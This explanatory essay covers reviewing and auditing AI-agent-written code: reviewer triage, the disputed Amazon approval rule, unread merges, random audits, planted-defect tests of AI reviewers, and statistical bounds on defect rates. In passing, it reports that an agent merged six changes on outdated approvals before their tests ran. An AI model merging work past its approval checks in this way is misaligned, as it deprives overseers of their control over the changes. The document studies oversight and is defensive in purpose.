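Suppose a payments team gets 30 difficult changes a week and has three reviewers, each with time for ten careful reviews. Priya catches 60% of serious faults when she reads carefully, and her two colleagues each catch 40%. If each reviewer takes ten changes, the team catches 47% of the faults on average. If Priya takes all 30, she has a third of the usual time for each, and she must still catch more than 47% of the faults to beat the even split. If she needs the full time, the queue grows by 20 changes a week.

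The team can do better than an even split by giving Priya the ten changes where her extra skill matters most. These are the changes where a specialist's value, calculated as the expected loss multiplied by the skill gap between her and her colleagues, is highest.

Under this arrangement, Priya's colleagues still review only the easier changes, so they won't learn to judge the hard ones. If she leaves, the team's catch rate on the hardest changes drops to 40%. A colleague could review some of those changes first and compare notes with her afterwards. This takes more time now but gives the team a second expert later. SofiaWL involves a similar trade-off, with a smaller gain in expertise than WhoDo but more people who know the vulnerable files.

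Teams may have less room to spread the work than the simulations suggest. In the Harvard sample, people who already knew the code did most of the reviews, and a small team may have only one such person.

Agents may also make familiarity harder to measure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, about 90% of which Claude now writes. Few people ever knew all of a large codebase, but a recommender works only if somebody knows each part. If an engineer submits 50 agent-written changes to a folder without reading them closely, a score based on past edits will identify that engineer as the folder's expert. Written review comments are probably a safer signal because they show that a person engaged with the code, provided the system can exclude comments that an agent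 wrote.

### Senior approval for AI-assisted changes

Some companies use a much simpler rule and require a senior engineer to approve any change made with AI. One of the engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described such a rule. The best-known example is Amazon, but the reports about it conflict.

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that prevented customers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president. According to the report, he wrote that engineers below senior level needed someone more senior to approve any change made with AI. Rogelberg's Fortune article *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026) presented this as one of the new safeguards Treadwell planned to introduce, but also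 included Amazon's denial that any such requirement existed.

Amazon published a reply saying that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reporting suggests that managers were more worried about AI than this reply implies. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting. The earlier version listed AI-assisted changes among the causes of a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon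 imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, citing internal documents, reports that temporary measures applied to about 335 systems, including ordering and payments.

Treadwell's note may have described a plan that Amazon dropped, or a practice in one part of the company. Either would fit both the report and the denial. Since Amazon says the rule doesn't exist, its experience can't show whether such rules work.

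Amazon's cloud business, AWS, did confirm a separate measure. After an earlier outage in one of its services, it introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems customers use. The Stack noted that AWS didn't define "peer" or say whether the rule covered access by agents. A peer could be another junior engineer, so this rule doesn't require senior approval either.

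There is a reasonable case for requiring senior approval. A junior engineer may not be able to tell when an agent's code is subtly wrong, and in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students understood their code less well when an agent wrote it. The rule also makes a named, experienced person responsible for the change.

If senior engineers had to approve every AI-written change from the rest of the team, they would have to review nearly everything the others submit. Suppose a team has three senior engineers and seven others, with the output that He and colleagues recorded, about 44 changes a month per developer and 90% of them written by AI. The seven would submit about 277 AI-written changes a month, or 92 for each senior engineer. At 15 minutes per change, each senior engineer would spend 23 hours a month on these reviews, on top of their existing ones. They would probably start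 approving changes without reading them.

Seniority is also a poor substitute for knowledge of the code. A senior engineer who works on search may know less about refunds than a junior engineer on the payments team. Because the rule depends on knowing who used AI, it gives junior engineers a reason not to mention that they used it.

The measures the reports describe for Amazon's 335 critical systems are better targeted, because they depend on how much harm a failure would do rather than on who or what wrote the code. A company could require a specialist's approval for systems like these and let ordinary reviewers handle AI-written changes elsewhere. It would still need a way to catch the logging change, which could expose customers' passwords from a system nobody had labeled critical.

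## Auditing changes that no expert read

The shop might find the logging change if an expert later read a sample of the changes that no specialist had seen. When experts read only flagged changes, they learn how many of those were harmless, but not how many harmful changes the score ranked too low. Incidents reveal some of the harmful changes, but the logging change would expose passwords without breaking anything, so it would enter the score's training data as a safe change.

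### How much goes unread

Developers often merge agents' work without anyone else's approval. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, sampled 2,019 public GitHub changes by 194 users of Claude Code. The users merged 95% of the changes themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The second figure matters more, because at many companies developers merge their own changes after a colleague approves them.

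These figures don't describe companies in general. The developers Hua studied made about two-thirds of their changes in their own repositories, where there may be no colleague to review them. Hua could use only changes whose public descriptions named a Claude model, about 1% of merged Claude Code changes. A missing approval doesn't prove that nobody checked the change. The author may have read every line, and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* warns that maintainers can inspect a change without leaving a trace.

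Other samples show much more review. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in the average project, 34.5% of agent-written changes and 30.5% of human-written ones merged with no human review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that, in open-source code from 224 organisations with AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of those from accounts that had merged 300 or more changes in a quarter. At Vercel, 58% of changes to the largest codebase merge without human review. Even where most changes are reviewed, a lot of code has been read only by its author or by nobody.

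### Ways to find what triage missed

| Method | What it can detect | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits after merging | Defects an expert can see, including those that haven't yet caused harm | Days or weeks |
| Heavier sampling near the threshold | A cut-off in the wrong place | Weeks or months, once there are enough audits |
| Planted defects | The share of known defects that reviewers miss | As soon as the review ends |
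| Tracking reverts and incidents | Harm that someone noticed and traced | Hours to months |

In a random audit, the organisation picks changes at random from everything that merged without expert review. An expert reads each one as carefully as a flagged change and records any problem serious enough to have blocked the merge. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes a similar practice, in which people review a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. Clinton doesn't give the sample size or say what reviewers found.

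Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* describes a company where, once a week, people review every change the AI has approved. This avoids sampling error, but it mostly shortens authors' waits rather than reducing reviewers' hours. A bad change could also run for a week before anyone reads it.

Planting defects in code measures how well the people or software checking it can find them. Anthropic's staff try to get malicious changes past its new AI reviewers. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small test of this kind, in which AI auditors received a clean and a faulty version of each of 12 short programming exercises. The clean versions matter because an auditor that flagged everything would catch every defect. A human expert needed only about five minutes to check each pair, but planting a believable fault in a real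 payment system would take much longer.

When the reviewers are people, the organisation has to make sure that a planted defect can't reach customers. It should also plant few defects, because reviewers would find them more easily if there were many, and so look better than they are.

Tracking reverts and incidents takes no reviewing time, but the records take time to accumulate. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) follows each merged change for 90 days, counting later edits to its most-changed file and flagging those that look like reverts. Hua found reverts within 30 days for 17 of 5,878 merged changes (0.3%). In the same study, 16 of the 7,471 changes from the week before developers switched to newer models were reverted, compared with 2 of the 7,229 from the week after. This difference may overstate the improvement, because the 30 days weren't up for some of the later changes when Hua collected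 the data.

At Honeycomb, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, and incidents grew roughly in proportion. As with reverts, an organisation that tracks only the rate per merge, and not the total number, will miss the extra failures.

A script can check whether every merge followed the approval rules. Manji wrote one that looks for a passed test and an approval by someone other than the author, both on the exact version that merged. It found that an agent had merged seven interdependent changes into working copies of the code within a minute, six of them on outdated approvals and before their tests had started. But the script can't detect conditions that a reviewer attached to an approval. One engineer approved two changes on condition that someone fix an error first. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix.

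None of these methods shows whether anyone still understands the unread code. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this directly at AI companies by asking the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it to auditors at short notice and without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would pause any release that depends on the work. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Nobody has piloted the proposal yet.

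### Retro-inspection at a technology company

The most detailed account of experts rereading merged code predates coding agents. *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a large, unnamed technology company. Its engineers already reviewed and tested their code, but managers worried that close colleagues went easy on each other and that reviewers rushed. The company therefore began having experts from other divisions inspect code that had passed both steps.

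Managers choose the projects. Twenty inspectors work on them for about two weeks, in groups of two to four. Each group is meant to include a security expert. The inspectors explain what is wrong and why, the code's authors fix it, and the inspectors confirm the fix. Afterwards, everyone discusses how the defects got through and whether an automated tool could have caught them.

In seven rounds between 2019 and 2021, inspectors covered about 2.5 million lines and recorded 3,292 defects. Of these, 386 were security vulnerabilities, 193 were logic faults, and 2,713 broke coding standards or accepted good practice. The inspectors rated 527 of the defects as major, meaning the code failed to meet its requirements or could cause failures or security holes.

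That is about one major defect for every 4,700 lines, but the figure isn't an estimate for all the company's code. Managers picked some projects because they were known to cause problems, and others because they worked well. Some of the code had also gone in without the required review and testing. Still, the study shows that outside experts can find many serious defects after ordinary checks.

The paper reports effort only as people and weeks. Seven rounds with 20 inspectors for two weeks each come to 280 person-weeks, or 11,200 hours if everyone had worked on them full time, which would be about 21 hours per major defect. The inspectors actually spent fewer hours because they kept up their normal jobs, but the estimate leaves out the authors' time for fixes and arguments.

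The inspectors' normal jobs were also the main weakness. One inspector got through a fifth of a 50,000-line assignment. In the last round, the most productive inspector found 112 defects and the least productive found none. Outside inspectors often didn't know what the business needed from the code, so authors disputed their findings on logic, and some inspectors kept to comments about style to avoid arguments. An audit programme therefore needs hours set aside for auditing, and probably at least one auditor who knows the code.

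### What a clean audit proves

Suppose a share $p$ of the unread changes is harmful, and auditors recognise every harmful change they read. The chance that $n$ random audits find nothing is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 random audits find no harmful change, the organisation can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful changes is below about 1%. With 3,000 clean audits, the bound is about 0.1%. Finding one harmful change in $n$ audits raises the bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and finding two raises it to about $6.3/n$.

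If auditors catch only a share $s$ of the harmful changes they read, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$. If they catch half, the bound doubles, so 300 clean audits show only that the rate of harmful changes is below about 2%, and 3,000 show that it is below about 0.2%.

A realistic estimate is that AI auditors catch about half of the defective code they read. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), models from three families read 110 defective pieces of code, and 57 went undetected in every reading. Some of those pieces came from exercises with unclear instructions, so the auditors might do better on well-specified work.

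A company can estimate $s$ for its own auditors by planting defects, but a small test gives an imprecise estimate. If auditors find 10 of 20 planted defects, their true catch rate could be from about 27% to 73%. A cautious company would use 27%, which makes the bound nearly four times what it would be if auditors caught every defect.

Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that Customer.io, which makes marketing software, had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes. By the same arithmetic, the incident rate could still be as high as 0.6%, more than three times the rate across all changes in Meta's 2023 data. This is a good start, but 500 changes are too few to show that automatic approval is as safe as ordinary practice elsewhere.

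The bound also holds only for the kind of changes the auditors sampled. If the company switches to a new coding agent or loosens its cut-off, it has to restart the count from zero.

### What the audits cost

In the earlier worked example, experts spent 50 hours a week reading the 100 riskiest of 1,000 changes and left 900 unread, of which 4 were harmful. Reading those 900 for 30 minutes each would take 450 hours a week, or 5,850 hours over a 13-week quarter. At the same length, 300 audits take 150 hours, which is under 3% of the reading that triage avoided. The 3,000 audits needed for the tighter bound take 1,500 hours, or 26%.

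That comparison makes the audits look better than they are, because the organisation never had those 5,850 hours. It has 650 expert hours a quarter, so 300 audits would use 23% of them, and 3,000 would need more than twice the total.

The smaller audit also can't reliably detect a problem as small as the one in this example. Four harmful changes in 900 is a rate of 0.44%. If auditors catch half of the harmful changes they read, auditing 300 changes has about an even chance of finding none, while four harmful changes go through every week. An audit of this size can reveal a badly broken score, but it can't measure a rate of a few in a thousand.

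The number of audits needed for a given bound hardly depends on how many changes merge, so large companies can audit a smaller share of their changes. At ten minutes each, reading all 331,720 changes that RADAR merged at Meta would have taken about 55,000 hours. Auditing 3,000 of them would take 500 hours, less than 1% of that. But if auditors caught only half of the harmful changes they read, finding none would still be consistent with a harmful-change rate as high as 0.2%, which is above Meta's overall incident rate in 2023. Meta can learn more about severe incidents from its incident records, so its auditors would do better to look for the more common defects that never become incidents, such as weak security checks and unmaintainable code.

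### How audit results should move the threshold

Purely random audits use auditors' time on many changes that nobody would consider reviewing. An organisation that wants to know where to set its cut-off can sample more heavily just below it, as long as every unread change could still be selected. The logging change would probably have had a very low score, so an audit of only borderline changes would have missed it.

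Suppose the shop treats the 100 changes just below its cut-off as one group and the other 800 as another. Each week it audits ten changes from each group, which takes 10 hours in total. After 20 weeks, auditors have found 4 serious defects in 200 borderline changes and 1 in 200 of the rest. Those rates, 2% and 0.5%, suggest about 2 defects a week in the borderline group and 4 in the larger one, or 6 in 900 changes (0.67%). A plain average of the 400 audits would give 1.25%, nearly double that rate, because borderline changes make up half of the audits but only a ninth of the unread changes.

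If each review takes 30 minutes and 2% of reviews in the borderline group find a serious defect, experts would spend about 25 hours per serious defect found. If such a defect typically costs the shop more than 25 hours of expert time does, the shop should lower the cut-off and review those changes before they merge. To free up the time, it should make the same calculation for the changes just above the cut-off and stop reviewing them if the reviews find too few serious defects.

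Moving the cut-off won't help with the defect in the larger group, because the shop might have to review hundreds of harmless changes to catch it. If the defect was the logging change, a new rule for code that records customers' requests would require much less reviewing. The audited changes are also useful for retraining the score, because the shop picked them at random rather than by score.

Before it sees any results, a company should decide what defect rate it will tolerate. It should loosen the cut-off only when the upper bound on the defect rate falls below that level. Thirty audits that find no defects are still consistent with a defect rate of 10%. Tightening the cut-off needs less evidence, since one defect that could have destroyed customer data is reason enough to look for others like it.

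Random audits would also have helped when Meta relaxed RADAR's cut-off. Adams and colleagues judged that step only by comparing results before and after it. Auditors could have measured the added risk directly by sampling changes that fell between the old and new cut-offs.

### A trial of what review adds

Audits show which defects remain in unread changes, but not how many of them a reviewer would have caught. Comparing reviewed changes with unreviewed ones doesn't provide that number either, because the reviewed changes were riskier to begin with. RADAR's incident figures have the same problem.

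An organisation could measure the effect of review by randomly choosing which changes get it among those scoring just above or below the threshold, where the organisation is unsure whether review is worthwhile. A person would have to approve each chosen change before it merges. Months later, the organisation would compare reverts, incidents and follow-up fixes between the reviewed and unreviewed groups. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck would be the effect of review.

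Some authors will ask for a review even when the draw doesn't require one. Their changes should stay in the group the draw assigned, because moving them would bring back the selection bias that the trial is meant to remove. The result will somewhat understate the effect of review.

If review cut the revert rate from 2% to 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reviewing one group would take about 575 hours at 15 minutes per review, though the organisation would have spent some of that time on changes above the cut-off anyway. A company of Meta's size could collect enough changes within days.

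A trial like this would measure the value of review only for borderline changes. Review may add nothing for the safest 5% of changes and a great deal for the riskiest. Reverts are a poor measure of design quality, so auditors could also grade a sample from both groups without knowing which changes a person had reviewed.

The published accounts of automatic merging at Meta, Vercel, Anthropic, Intercom and Mirage don't report such a trial. The nearest equivalent is Meta's randomised test of warnings and recommended reviewers, which covered only the riskiest 5% of changes and measured how people reviewed them, not whether fewer failed. At Vercel, authors chose which of their low-risk changes to have reviewed. If those changes had been chosen at random, Vercel's experiment would have been such a trial.
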